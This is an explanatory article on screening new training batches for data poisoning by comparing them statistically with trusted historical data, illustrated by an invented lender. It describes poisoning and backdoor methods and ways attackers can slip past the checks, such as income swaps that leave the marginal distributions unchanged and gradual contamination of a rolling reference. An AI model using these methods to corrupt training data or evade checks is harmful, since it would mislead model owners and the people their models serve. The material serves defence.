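# Detecting Poisoned Training Data by Comparing New Batches with Trusted Historical Data

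## Checking new training data against vetted data

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from its training data, so an attacker who can add or alter that data can change how the model behaves. This is called data poisoning. Models that are regularly retrained on new data face this risk repeatedly, because each batch gives an attacker another opportunity. One defence is to compare each new batch with older data that someone has already examined and approved. If the two differ in ways that chance would rarely produce, the model's owner investigates before training on the new batch.

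A *candidate batch* is new data proposed for training but not yet admitted. The *trusted reference* is the older, vetted data. The *admission check* compares the two, then admits the batch, holds it for review, or rejects it.

Suppose a lender trains a model to predict which applicants will default. Each month it gathers 10,000 new loan records. A record holds the applicant's annual income, the amount of the loan, the years the applicant has spent in the current job, the broker who brought the application, and the outcome: repaid or defaulted. Brokers supply everything except the outcome, which comes from the lender's own books. The lender also keeps a trusted reference of past loans, so large that its percentages carry practically no sampling error, and in it 5% of loans end in default. (The lender and all its figures are invented.)

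### How new data reach a model

Owners retrain models because the data those models handle changes over time. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, describes the resulting decay as natural and expected, and advises regular updates. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish two ways of updating a model, both of which attackers have managed to poison. In periodic retraining, the system stores incoming data in a buffer until the model's performance falls below a threshold or the model has answered a fixed number of queries, then retrains on the buffer, either alone or merged with earlier information. In incremental updating, the system evaluates the model on each new item as it arrives and adjusts the model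 at once.

If a model is retrained periodically, an attacker has until the retraining date to get records into the buffer, either at the source or by tampering with the store. A predictable date makes the attack easier. The NSA guidance describes "frontrunning" attacks on Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots twice a month at known times. Someone who edits a page shortly before a snapshot can get the edit copied into training sets before other editors correct it. According to an analysis the agencies cite, attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

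When a model is updated incrementally, each record takes effect on arrival, so an attacker does not have to wait for retraining. There is also no batch to compare with vetted data unless the owner creates one by delaying the updates. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) notes that attackers with access to both the inputs and the labels of the training data gain most when training runs online like this. In a well-known case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it and picked up offensive statements (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*).

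The need to retrain a model sometimes gives attackers a chance to poison its data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of models that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because normal readings drift. During retraining, an attacker can feed in signals that mimic those of corrupted sensors. The detector learns to classify these signals as normal and later misses the real attack.

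The lender retrains monthly from a buffer, so its records already come as a batch and can wait for a check.

### What attackers want and what they do

Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning into three kinds by aim. *Indiscriminate* poisoning, which a rival of the lender might attempt, makes the model err as often as possible on ordinary inputs. *Targeted* poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs, such as one person's applications, without affecting others. *Backdoor* poisoning trains the model to react to a trigger. For example, a dishonest broker could submit records in which every loan amount ends in 77 and every borrower repays. The model may then learn to associate that ending with repayment, which the broker's later clients could exploit by asking for $17,077. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) classes the backdoor as a special case of targeted poisoning. According to NIST, backdoor attacks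 are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

These aims differ in how visible their results are. General damage usually shows up in standard performance figures, as NIST observes, but only after the model has been trained. Targeted errors and backdoors mostly do not. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy on a clean test set stays normal because a targeted attack affects very few inputs and a backdoor's trigger is absent from clean test data. An owner who only tests the finished model will therefore miss most of these attacks, which is a major reason to inspect the data before training.

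An attacker can insert new records or modify existing ones. Cheng and colleagues mention attacks that add only legitimate examples, chosen so that together they bias what the model learns.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines *label flipping* as changing the labels in training data without altering the data they belong to. In the lender's case, an insider with access to the books would mark defaulted loans as repaid. An attacker who chooses labels well can flip fewer of them. Toreini and colleagues cite work on support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, in which the attacker had to flip 40% of the labels to impair the model when choosing at random, but only 10% when selecting them deliberately. Flipping can also target a specific group. NIST describes attacks on a whole subpopulation, which the attacker defines by a few features, such as being one broker's clients.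 These attacks need a number of poisoned records proportional to the size of the group.

In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker changes only the inputs and the labels remain correct, so checking labels does not reveal the poison. NIST considers this a realistic threat wherever someone other than the attacker does the labelling, as when anyone may submit a file to a malware database but antivirus tools are used to label it. The lender's brokers are in the same position, since they can misstate an income but cannot change the outcome. Inspecting the records by eye does little good. Han and colleagues report an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators reviewed poisoned samples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those that altered features and kept the label. Those attacks were tuned to look harmless, but a false income needs no such tuning, because a reviewer cannot tell whether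 a figure such as 27,000 is true by looking at it.

The *poisoned share* of a batch, written ε, is the fraction of its records that are poisoned, and it can be very small. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images from the web, could have been enough for an attacker's purpose. That share is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M but a single record in the lender's batch, so the percentage from one setting cannot be applied directly to the other.

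Two other defences are easy to confuse with an admission check. Cryptographic hashes, which the NSA guidance recommends, reveal whether anyone has altered a file in storage or transmission, but they don't detect a false income that the broker typed in before the file was hashed. Robust training, which Cheng and colleagues call robustification, modifies the learning algorithm to tolerate poisoned data that an admission check would try to keep out.

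### The check as a statistical test

Cheng and colleagues compare a safe set, Dₛ, which the defender already has, with an unknown set, Dᵤ, which the defender receives. For the lender, these are the trusted reference and this month's candidate batch. Each set is a sample from a distribution, which determines how often each kind of record appears in the long run. The *null hypothesis* is that both sets come from the same distribution. A *two-sample test* measures how far the sets differ and how compatible that difference is with the null hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues use non-parametric tests, which don't assume that the distribution has a particular shape, such as a bell curve. They also assume that the safe set comes from the same distribution as the data the model will meet in use. If it doesn't, agreement with the safe set is much weaker evidence that the unknown set is safe.

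Such a test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a lender expects 500 of this month's 10,000 loans to default, based on the trusted reference data, but 560 do. If the true default rate is 5%, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 22, so 560 is about 2.75 standard deviations above the expected count. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur in about 6 of every 1,000 clean months, so the p-value is about 0.006.

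The p-value is computed on the assumption that nothing has changed, so it does not mean there is a 0.6% chance that the batch is clean. The probability of poisoning also depends on how often anyone attacks the lender and on what else could have raised the default rate.

The lender flags any batch whose p-value falls below a chosen threshold, perhaps 0.01. A *false alarm* is a clean batch that gets flagged, and a *missed detection* is a poisoned batch that passes. The threshold sets the *false alarm rate*, the share of clean batches flagged, because p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis holds. At 0.01, one clean batch in a hundred is flagged on average, or about one every eight years for a lender that checks monthly. The threshold alone doesn't determine the *detection rate*, the share of poisoned batches flagged, which also depends on what the attacker did. For example,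 if the poison adds 20 defaults to an otherwise average month, the lender counts 520, the p-value is about 0.36, and the batch passes.

All of these methods treat differences between the new and vetted data as the result of sampling chance or a change in the source. But an attacker who knows the test can design poisoned data to pass it. Cheng and colleagues try to solve this problem with tests that depend on a secret key.

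### Columns, combinations and outcomes

The default rate is a single number, and the lender has several columns to compare. The *marginal distribution* of a variable is how often each of its values occurs, ignoring other variables. The *joint distribution* of several variables is how often each combination of their values occurs. The *conditional distribution* of one variable given another is how often each of its values occurs among records with a given value of the other.

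Suppose a client who earns $85,000 borrows $45,000 and repays it, but the broker changes the income on the record to $27,000. Neither value is unusual by itself, since a fifth of the lender's borrowers earn under $30,000 and one loan in ten is above $40,000. If income and loan amount were independent, 2% of records, or 200 a month, would combine an income under $30,000 with a loan above $40,000. But the lender seldom grants large loans to people on low incomes, and the combination makes up only 0.05% of records in the trusted reference, or 5 in 10,000. Because only the combination is unusual, checking each column separately would miss the change.

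A test on the whole batch will not detect one extra large loan to a low earner, since 6 such loans where the lender expects 5 is not unusual. A broker who wants the model to classify these loans as safe needs more of them. He can create them by swapping the recorded incomes of a well-paid client with a large loan and a poorly paid client with a small one, which leaves the overall set of values in the income and loan columns unchanged. After 100 such swaps, 200 records are altered, so 2% of the batch is poisoned.

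| Records in the batch | Clean | After 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, large loan | 5 | 105 |
| Low income, smaller loan | 1,995 | 1,895 |
| Higher income, large loan | 995 | 895 |
| Higher income, smaller loan | 7,005 | 7,105 |
| All low incomes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All large loans | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both marginal distributions are unchanged because the broker has only moved values around. The joint and conditional distributions have changed, with the share of low earners who have a large loan rising from 0.25% to 5.25%.

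With the outcome included, there is a further distinction to draw. Write X for the inputs (income, amount, years in the job, broker) and Y for the outcome. Then

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

where P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, P(Y | X) is the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X, Y) is the joint distribution of everything. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, point out that a change in either factor requires a change in the joint distribution.

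*Covariate drift* is a change in P(X). If the lender opens a branch in a university town, its applicants become younger and poorer, though an applicant with any given profile may be just as likely to default as before. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X), which means that outcomes change for the same kind of applicant. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of a young credit applicant with a low rating who would once have been accepted and is now refused. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), like Webb and colleagues, uses "concept drift" more broadly for any change in the joint distribution, while *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for a change in P(Y | X). The narrower sense suits an admission check better, because the two changes call for different comparisons.

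Poisoning can change P(X), P(Y | X) or both, depending on the method. Inserted records with truthful outcomes may alter P(X) without affecting P(Y | X), while flipped labels change only P(Y | X). If the insider marks 100 defaults among one broker's clients as repaid, and 100 repaid loans elsewhere as defaults, the overall default rate stays at 5%, and neither the individual inputs nor their combinations change. A check on the inputs alone cannot detect this, however large the batch. Pham and colleagues describe this blind spot in drift detectors that monitor only P(X). The broker's swapped incomes change both distributions because they create unusual applicants and attach other people's repayment records to them.

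*Natural drift* is change that comes from the world or from how the data are collected, without an attacker. It takes the same forms as change caused by an attacker. If one broker's clients began to repay more reliably while borrowers elsewhere fell behind, the lender's records could shift in the same way the insider made them shift, and a two-sample test would return the same p-value.

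## The trusted reference dataset

An admission check can show that a candidate batch differs from the trusted reference, but not which of the two is wrong. The check is only as reliable as the owner's reasons for trusting the older data. Usually the owner trusts it because it came from a trusted source, because someone has audited the records, or because models trained on them have worked well for some time.

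### Why owners trust data, and when they shouldn't

Some columns of a dataset can be trustworthy when others are not. The lender has more reason to trust the repayment outcomes in its old records, which come from its own accounts, than the incomes, which brokers supplied.

A reliable source can also change hands. Han and colleagues describe how an attacker could have gained control of part of LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that the dataset still linked to. The attacker could then have served images of their choice from the original addresses.

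A source can supply misleading data even if nobody has tampered with it. Malware detectors often learn from labels supplied by antivirus software. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) presents an attack that exploits differences in where the antivirus software and the detector draw the line between harmful and harmless files. In the heaviest setting, with one of two antivirus label sources, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average, and most of the defences tested barely reduced that rate.

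Manual audits catch some kinds of poison much better than others. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports the study of 48 professional annotators that Han and colleagues cite. Each annotator inspected 1,000 small images, 100 of them poisoned. The annotators caught about 92% of the poisoned images when only the label was false, and about 89% when the attacker had changed both label and image. When only the image had changed, they missed over 86%, which is close to chance, since marking a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. Even if an audit removes 92% of the falsely labelled records from a dataset where they make up 10%, about 1% of the remaining records are still poisoned.

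The lender's auditors have an advantage over people looking at images, because they can compare a recorded income with a tax return. Each comparison takes time, so the lender can check only a small part of its data this way.

Good performance over several years is evidence against indiscriminate poisoning, but only weak evidence against a backdoor. If a broker planted loans ending in 77 two years ago and has not yet exploited them, the lender's models will have performed normally ever since.

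### How much reference data a check needs

The size of the reference limits how small a difference the check can detect. Suppose the lender estimates a percentage p from n records in the batch and m records in the reference. If nothing has changed, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) )

The lender's m is so large that 1/m hardly matters, which is why 560 defaults instead of the expected 500 gave a p-value of 0.006. With a reference of only 10,000 loans, the same gap would give a p-value of just over 0.05, and the batch would pass. Larger batches would help only up to a point, because 1/m stays in the sum however large n becomes.

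Rare combinations need much more data. Low earners with large loans make up 0.05% of the lender's records, so a reference of 2,000 loans would contain one on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none. To estimate that share with a standard error of a tenth of its value, the lender needs about 100 such loans, which takes about 200,000 records. Checking each broker separately splits even that many records into small samples. If 100 brokers bring in equal business, each has 2,000 loans in the reference, and a new broker has none.

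Some detectors for images need far fewer examples. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried 3 to 50 clean images per class. They train a network on the suspect data, then approximate its internal representation of each image by a weighted average of the representations of clean images from the same class, and look for a deviation that many images share. With very few clean images, detection suffered because the images didn't cover the normal variety within a class and gave an unreliable threshold. The detection rate levelled off at about 30 images per class, though more images still reduced false alarms.

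This works with a small reference because the method judges whether an image resembles clean ones, using features that a network has already learned. A small reference is not enough to estimate how often a rare kind of loan occurs, because the lender has to count such loans. It is not always enough for judging individual records either. Han and colleagues report that the accuracy of a method called De-Pois drops from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified part of the training data shrinks from 20% to 0.5%. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which concerns models that predict a number, reports that a method called DUTI, which relies on a small trusted set, did well in general but poorly on a standard dataset of house prices.

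### Fixed, rolling and audited references

A clean reference dataset can still be a poor basis for comparison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests a check that flags text samples by comparing word frequencies in a suspect dataset with those in a reference. One version uses Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, as the reference, and the other uses a clean copy of the dataset that the attacker poisoned. Word frequencies can differ from Alpaca's because the topics differ, whereas any difference from the clean copy comes from the poison. However, an owner who had the clean copy could train on it and would not need the check.

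Old data can also be unsuitable because the world has changed since someone vetted them. Drift detectors handle this with different types of reference window, which the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) illustrates. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of e-commerce data, uses two of them. A *fixed reference* is collected before any drift and compared with every later part of the stream. A *rolling reference* is the stretch of data just before the current one and moves forward with the stream.

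Suppose the economy weakens and the lender's true default rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a month. After a year it is 5.6%, so a typical clean batch contains 560 defaults. If the lender still compares batches with the original 5% and flags any with a p-value below 0.01, it will flag more than half of its clean batches instead of one in a hundred. These alarms reflect a real change in the data, but they no longer help the lender find poison.

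An attacker cannot alter a fixed reference by poisoning later batches, but drift can still hide the poisoning. The insider with access to the books could mark 60 of the 560 defaults as repaid, which would bring the count back to 500 and make the poisoned batch match the reference better than a clean one would.

If the lender compares each batch with the previous month's, it expects 555 defaults and typically sees 560, so the false alarm rate stays close to 1%. But the reference then contains only 10,000 loans, which makes the check less sensitive. Any poison that gets through also becomes part of the next month's reference, so an attacker who slowly increases the amount of poison can shift the reference with each batch.

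A longer window contains more data but lags further behind current data. If the lender used the previous twelve months as its reference, it would flag about one clean batch in eight. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for detectors that monitor a model's performance, in which large windows can improve accuracy but miss rapid changes, while small ones catch sudden changes but can miss gradual ones.

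The lender could instead keep its original reference as a fixed core and add only records that pass a separate audit. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, recommend trusted seed data with controlled updates for a similar problem. Each month the lender might draw 200 loans at random from the batch, check the incomes against tax returns, and add the loans that pass. A false record would enter the reference only if the auditors drew it and failed to recognise it.

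The audit may also expose an attack that the statistical check missed. If a broker has altered 200 of the 10,000 records, a random sample of 200 will contain about four of them, with about a 2% chance of containing none. If the broker has altered only ten, the sample has an 82% chance of missing them all.

However, audited additions accumulate slowly. A year of audits adds 2,400 loans, so the default rate estimated from them has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, while the rate itself has moved by 0.6 points. If the lender mixed these loans into a very large core, they would hardly change its percentages, and the false alarms would continue. The lender would do better to keep them separate and, when a batch differs from the core, check whether the audited loans differ from it in the same direction.

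### When the reference is contaminated

Each of these arrangements starts from data that the owner believes is clean. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when that belief is wrong by mixing some poison into the trusted examples, which they call the *base set*, for five defences that rely on those examples being clean.

| Defence | Purpose | Poison in base set | Result with clean base set | Result with contaminated base set |
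|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Find poisoned images | 1 in 100 | Finds 99.95% | Finds 3.11% |
| MNTD | Find models with a backdoor | 10 in 1,000 | AUC 99.92% | AUC 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 in 1,000 | Attack succeeds 18.83% of the time | Attack succeeds 62.67% of the time |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 in 1,000 | Attack succeeds 12.58% of the time | Attack succeeds 81.82% of the time |
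| MW-Net | Train despite false labels | 20 in 100 | Model accuracy 91.18% | Model accuracy 81.84% |

AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that these defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the base set is poisoned. Their figures support this most directly for I-BAU, which failed at 0.8%. The Frequency Detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy at 20%. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both put a trigger on some of the base images and retrain the model on them so that it unlearns the backdoor. I-BAU may fail at a lower poisoning rate because it puts the trigger on fewer images, so a few poisoned ones can more easily counteract the retraining.

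Zeng and colleagues also found that existing automated methods for extracting a clean base set from contaminated data often did worse than random selection. In one attack, a method that picks the images closest to a typical member of their class selected only poisoned images from the attacked class, while 90% of randomly selected images would have been clean.

Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, relies on the large errors that a model trained on clean data makes on poisoned data. It looks for the split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part does worst on the other. A small network weights each item based on the model's error on it. The method then combines the weights from several runs and keeps the highest-ranked items. It assumes that less than half of the data is poisoned. They report that it selected entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks.

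Meta-Sift could help an owner who has no vetted data, but it is not designed to find all the poisoned data. When Han and colleagues used its ranking in reverse, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, they removed at most about 105 of 500 poisoned ones.

None of the five defences in the table is a two-sample test. Liu, Guo and Dong contaminated the reference data of such a test, but they studied queries sent to language models, not training data. They wanted to detect people who copy a hosted model by sending it many queries and collecting the answers. Their detector turns each query into a vector and compares a window of 1,500 queries with past legitimate traffic using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two samples. It sets the threshold by comparing batches of past traffic with each other. To contaminate the reference, they mixed attack queries into the past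 traffic and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack queries in the reference | Clean windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack traffic flagged | Windows with 10% attack traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 1% contamination, the detector missed many more of the weakest attacks, and the false alarm rate did not reveal the problem. With 5%, the reference had the same mixture as windows with 5% attack traffic, so the detector passed those windows and flagged most clean ones. With 10%, the same thing happened with windows containing 10% attack traffic. The 62.6% detection rate in the last row does not mean the detector recovered, because it flagged clean windows even more often.

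The percentages depend on the queries and the detector, but any comparison of two samples can fail in this way. If 2% of the loans in the lender's reference dataset had swapped incomes, a batch with 2% swapped incomes would match it, and a clean batch would appear to have too few low earners with large loans.

Contamination did much less harm in Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which examines single inputs to a trained model. The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records the loss, a measure of error, on each input after each change. If the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs, the model is probably processing them in the same way. This correlation tends to be weaker for an input with a backdoor trigger.

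Keenan and colleagues added images with the attacker's trigger to the trusted set of one image classifier. When the method averaged the correlation over all trusted images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 at 1% contamination, 0.971 at 2% and 0.931 at 5%. When it averaged within each class and kept the highest value, the AUROC fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

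The two studies try to detect different things. An input to the classifier either carries the trigger or doesn't, and one that does still differs greatly from a trusted set that is 95% clean. A window with 5% attack traffic is itself 95% clean, so a similar amount of contamination in the reference can hide it completely. In the query study, windows made up entirely of attack queries were still detected 100% of the time at every level of contamination. AUROC also measures how well the scores rank inputs without using a threshold, whereas Liu and colleagues set a threshold from the contaminated data. If an owner used the trusted set to choose a threshold for functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues suggest as one option, contamination might hurt detection more than the AUROC figures indicate.

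The lender is closer to the query study, because it is looking for a small share of poison in a mostly clean batch.

### Using known poison as well as clean data

An audit thorough enough to certify records as clean will sometimes find poisoned ones. Most defences discard these, but Han and colleagues use them in SAGE. They reason that a defence with only a clean reference has to treat every deviation from normal data as suspicious, including harmless ones, while confirmed poison shows which deviations to look for.

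In its standard test SAGE has 20 images verified as clean, two from each of ten classes, and two verified as poisoned. A network trained on a separate dataset turns images into vectors. SAGE then gives every other training image the score

score = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight wⱼ grows exponentially with the similarity between the two images. SAGE removes an image if its score is 0.5 or more.

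Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned by attacks that aim to have one chosen image misclassified. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, roughly a third to a half of them clean. It was less effective against four clean-label backdoor attacks, reducing their success rate from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

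The choice of clean examples also mattered. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when the examples were spread evenly over the classes, but 1,500 or more when they were drawn at random. This suggests that the lender include every broker and income group in an audit instead of auditing more loans of the most common kind.

SAGE still depends on correct verification, and Han and colleagues didn't test what happens when a poisoned image gets into the clean examples. SAGE also assumes that the remaining poison resembles the confirmed cases, but an attacker could vary the poison. Two confirmed income swaps might lead the lender to other swapped incomes, but they wouldn't help it find defaults that an insider had marked as repaid.

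## Comparing distributions

The lender can compare a new batch with the reference one column at a time, which is quick and easy to explain, or compare whole records, which takes more work but can detect changes in the relationships between columns.

### One column at a time

Suppose the lender sorts this month's loans by the applicant's income.

| Income band | Share of reference | Expected in batch | Observed in batch |
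|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 or more | 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| $30,000 to $59,999 | 30% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Under $30,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The *chi-squared test* suits data that fall into categories, such as income bands or brokers. It compares the observed count O in each category with the expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The highest band contributes 500²/5,000 = 50, the middle band nothing, and the lowest band 500²/2,000 = 125, so χ² is 175. With three bands, a clean batch's χ² exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time. The p-value for 175 is about 10⁻³⁸. This calculation treats the reference percentages as exact, which is reasonable for a very large reference. With a smaller reference, the owner would calculate the expected counts from both datasets combined.

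Credit companies often use the *population stability index*, or PSI, instead. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes it as the most widely used measure of its kind. If P is a band's share of the batch and q its share of the reference, then

PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q)

The highest band contributes −0.05 × ln(0.45/0.50), or 0.005, and the lowest contributes 0.05 × ln(0.25/0.20), or 0.011, for a total of about 0.016. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 indicates a small change, and a higher one indicates a substantial change. These limits are conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2. The lender's batch is far below all of them.

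So the same batch easily passes the PSI check but fails the χ² test by a large margin. PSI measures the size of a change and depends only on the percentages. χ² measures the evidence that there has been a change, so it also grows with the number of records.

| Records in the batch | PSI | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.75 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 17.5 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 175 | about 10⁻³⁸ |

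An owner checking whether a model is going stale can reasonably ignore a PSI of 0.016, but the usual alarm level of 0.1 is much too high for detecting poison. About 1,270 of the 10,000 applicants would have to move from the highest band to the lowest before PSI reached that level, and a dishonest broker could poison the data with far fewer false incomes. The chi-squared test, by contrast, is too sensitive on large batches, where it flags real changes that are too small to matter.

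For small changes, PSI multiplied by the number of records comes close to χ² when the reference is very large, and here the product is 164. According to the review of stability testing, Yurdakul and Naranjo proved that a suitably rescaled PSI follows the chi-squared distribution in large samples, and they recommend deriving the alarm level from that distribution. For the lender's three bands and a false alarm rate of 1%, the level would be about 0.0009. A fixed level of 0.1 can also be too low, since about a third of clean batches would exceed it with ten bands and only 100 records.

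PSI also becomes infinite when a category is empty in only one dataset, according to the review. If a broker has no loans in the reference data, the chi-squared formula above fails too, because it divides by an expected count of zero. The lender has to group new brokers together or check them separately.

Bands also hide changes within them. If a broker raises an income from $31,000 to $59,000, the loan stays in the middle band. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, or KS, avoids bands and suits numbers with many possible values, such as incomes. Let F(z) be the share of records with a value of z or less. Then

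KS = the largest value of |F_batch(z) − F_reference(z)| over all z

Suppose the shift in the lender's batch comes from 500 clients who earn $85,000 but are recorded as earning $27,000. The share of applicants at or below any income level between those two figures is then 5 percentage points too high, so KS is 0.05. A clean batch of 10,000 would show a gap of more than about 1.6 points only 1% of the time. KS responds to a difference anywhere in the range, while the Mann–Whitney test compares ranks and can miss large changes that balance out. KS is less sensitive at the extremes, where there are few records. The Anderson–Darling test gives the extremes more weight, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains.

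KS does not depend on how far the values have moved, only on how many records have crossed a given point. The *Wasserstein distance* takes account of both. For a single variable it is the total area between the two F curves. With samples of equal size, an owner can sort both and average the differences between values of the same rank:

W = (1/n) × Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th smallest values in the two samples. The result is in the units of the data. Moving 5% of the incomes by $58,000 gives a distance of $2,900. If the false incomes had dropped only from $61,000 to $29,000, KS would still be 0.05, but the Wasserstein distance would be $1,600.

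The Wasserstein distance is useful where the amount of change matters, though extreme values can dominate it. If a clerk types $85 million instead of $85,000 in a batch of 10,000 records, that one error adds about $8,500 to the distance but changes the KS statistic by at most 0.0001. No single alarm threshold suits every variable, because a distance in dollars means something different for incomes than for loan amounts.

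All these measures can miss a simple backdoor. Suppose a broker changes 100 loan amounts by a few dollars each so that they end in 77. The Wasserstein distance changes by less than a dollar, the KS statistic hardly changes, and almost every loan stays in its band. A chi-squared test on the last two digits would easily detect the change, since few people ask for amounts ending in 77, but the lender would have to think of checking those digits.

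### Comparing whole records

A chi-squared test on combinations of columns can detect the 100 income swaps described earlier, which no test on a single column can. The expected number of low earners with large loans is 5, but the new batch has 105, and this difference alone adds 100²/5 = 2,000 to χ².

However, the lender would have to choose the right two columns and sensible cut-offs. It can't just count every combination of every column. Ten bands each for income, loan amount and years in the job, together with 100 brokers and two outcomes, make 200,000 combinations, so most would be empty in any batch of 10,000 loans. Other methods instead measure how similar individual records are to each other.

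*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is a widely used method of this kind. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues define it in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) using functions that assign a number to each record. If two distributions are the same, every function has the same average on both. MMD is the largest difference between the two averages for any function in a chosen family.

Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. The owner chooses a *kernel*, a formula k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two records, and the kernel determines the family. The calculation then needs only three averages:

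MMD² = average k within the batch + average k within the reference − 2 × average k between the two

A simple kernel equals 1 if two applicants are in the same income band and 0 if they aren't. Two applicants from the batch share a band with probability 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.355. For two from the reference the probability is 0.38, and for one from each it is 0.365, so MMD² is 0.355 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.365 = 0.005. If the distributions were identical, all three probabilities would be equal and MMD² would be zero. The estimate that Gretton and colleagues use for samples leaves out comparisons of a record with itself, so it can be slightly negative when the distributions are identical.

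In practice, owners often use a *Gaussian kernel*:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the records and σ sets the kernel's width. The kernel equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. Before measuring distances, the lender has to put its columns on comparable scales. Otherwise, a difference of $1,000 in income would outweigh a difference of 30 years in the job. The lender also needs a rule for brokers, who have no natural order, such as treating any two different brokers as equally far apart.

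The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails. Similarly, if the lender's kernel adds a similarity for income to a similarity for loan amount, MMD² is the sum of its values for the two columns, and it stays at zero after the income swaps. If the kernel multiplies the similarities, as the Gaussian kernel does, two records count as similar only when they agree on both, and MMD² rises.

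Statisticians call a kernel *characteristic* if MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel has this property, but the guarantee applies to the full distributions. With a limited sample, a badly chosen width σ can still make a difference hard to distinguish from noise. A very small σ makes each record similar only to itself. If σ is very large, all records look alike and MMD can detect little more than a shift in the averages.

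A common choice is the *median heuristic*, which sets the width from the median distance between all the records in the two samples. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) calls it more principled to choose the kernel that gives the test the most *power*, the probability of detecting a real difference. The median distance reflects typical loans, so the resulting width may be too large for a small cluster of unusual ones. An owner selecting a kernel for its power should use separate data, because choosing and testing on the same records can produce extra false alarms.

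### Turning a distance into a p-value

MMD has no fixed alarm level, since its usual size in clean data depends on the kernel, the data and the number of records. A *permutation test* finds out what size to expect:

1. Calculate MMD² for the batch and the reference sample.
2. Pool all the records and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate MMD² for the random groups.
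4. Repeat the random division many times, say 999.
5. Add one to the number of random divisions with an MMD² at least as large as the real one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

If both sets come from the same distribution, it makes no difference which records carry the label "batch", so the real value should look like one of the random ones. The procedure works for energy distance, Wasserstein distance and most other measures. The number of repetitions limits how small the p-value can be. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses 60 to 80 permutations in an experiment on simulated data. With 80, the calculation above can't give a p-value below 1/81, or about 0.012, so a lender with a threshold of 0.01 would never flag anything.

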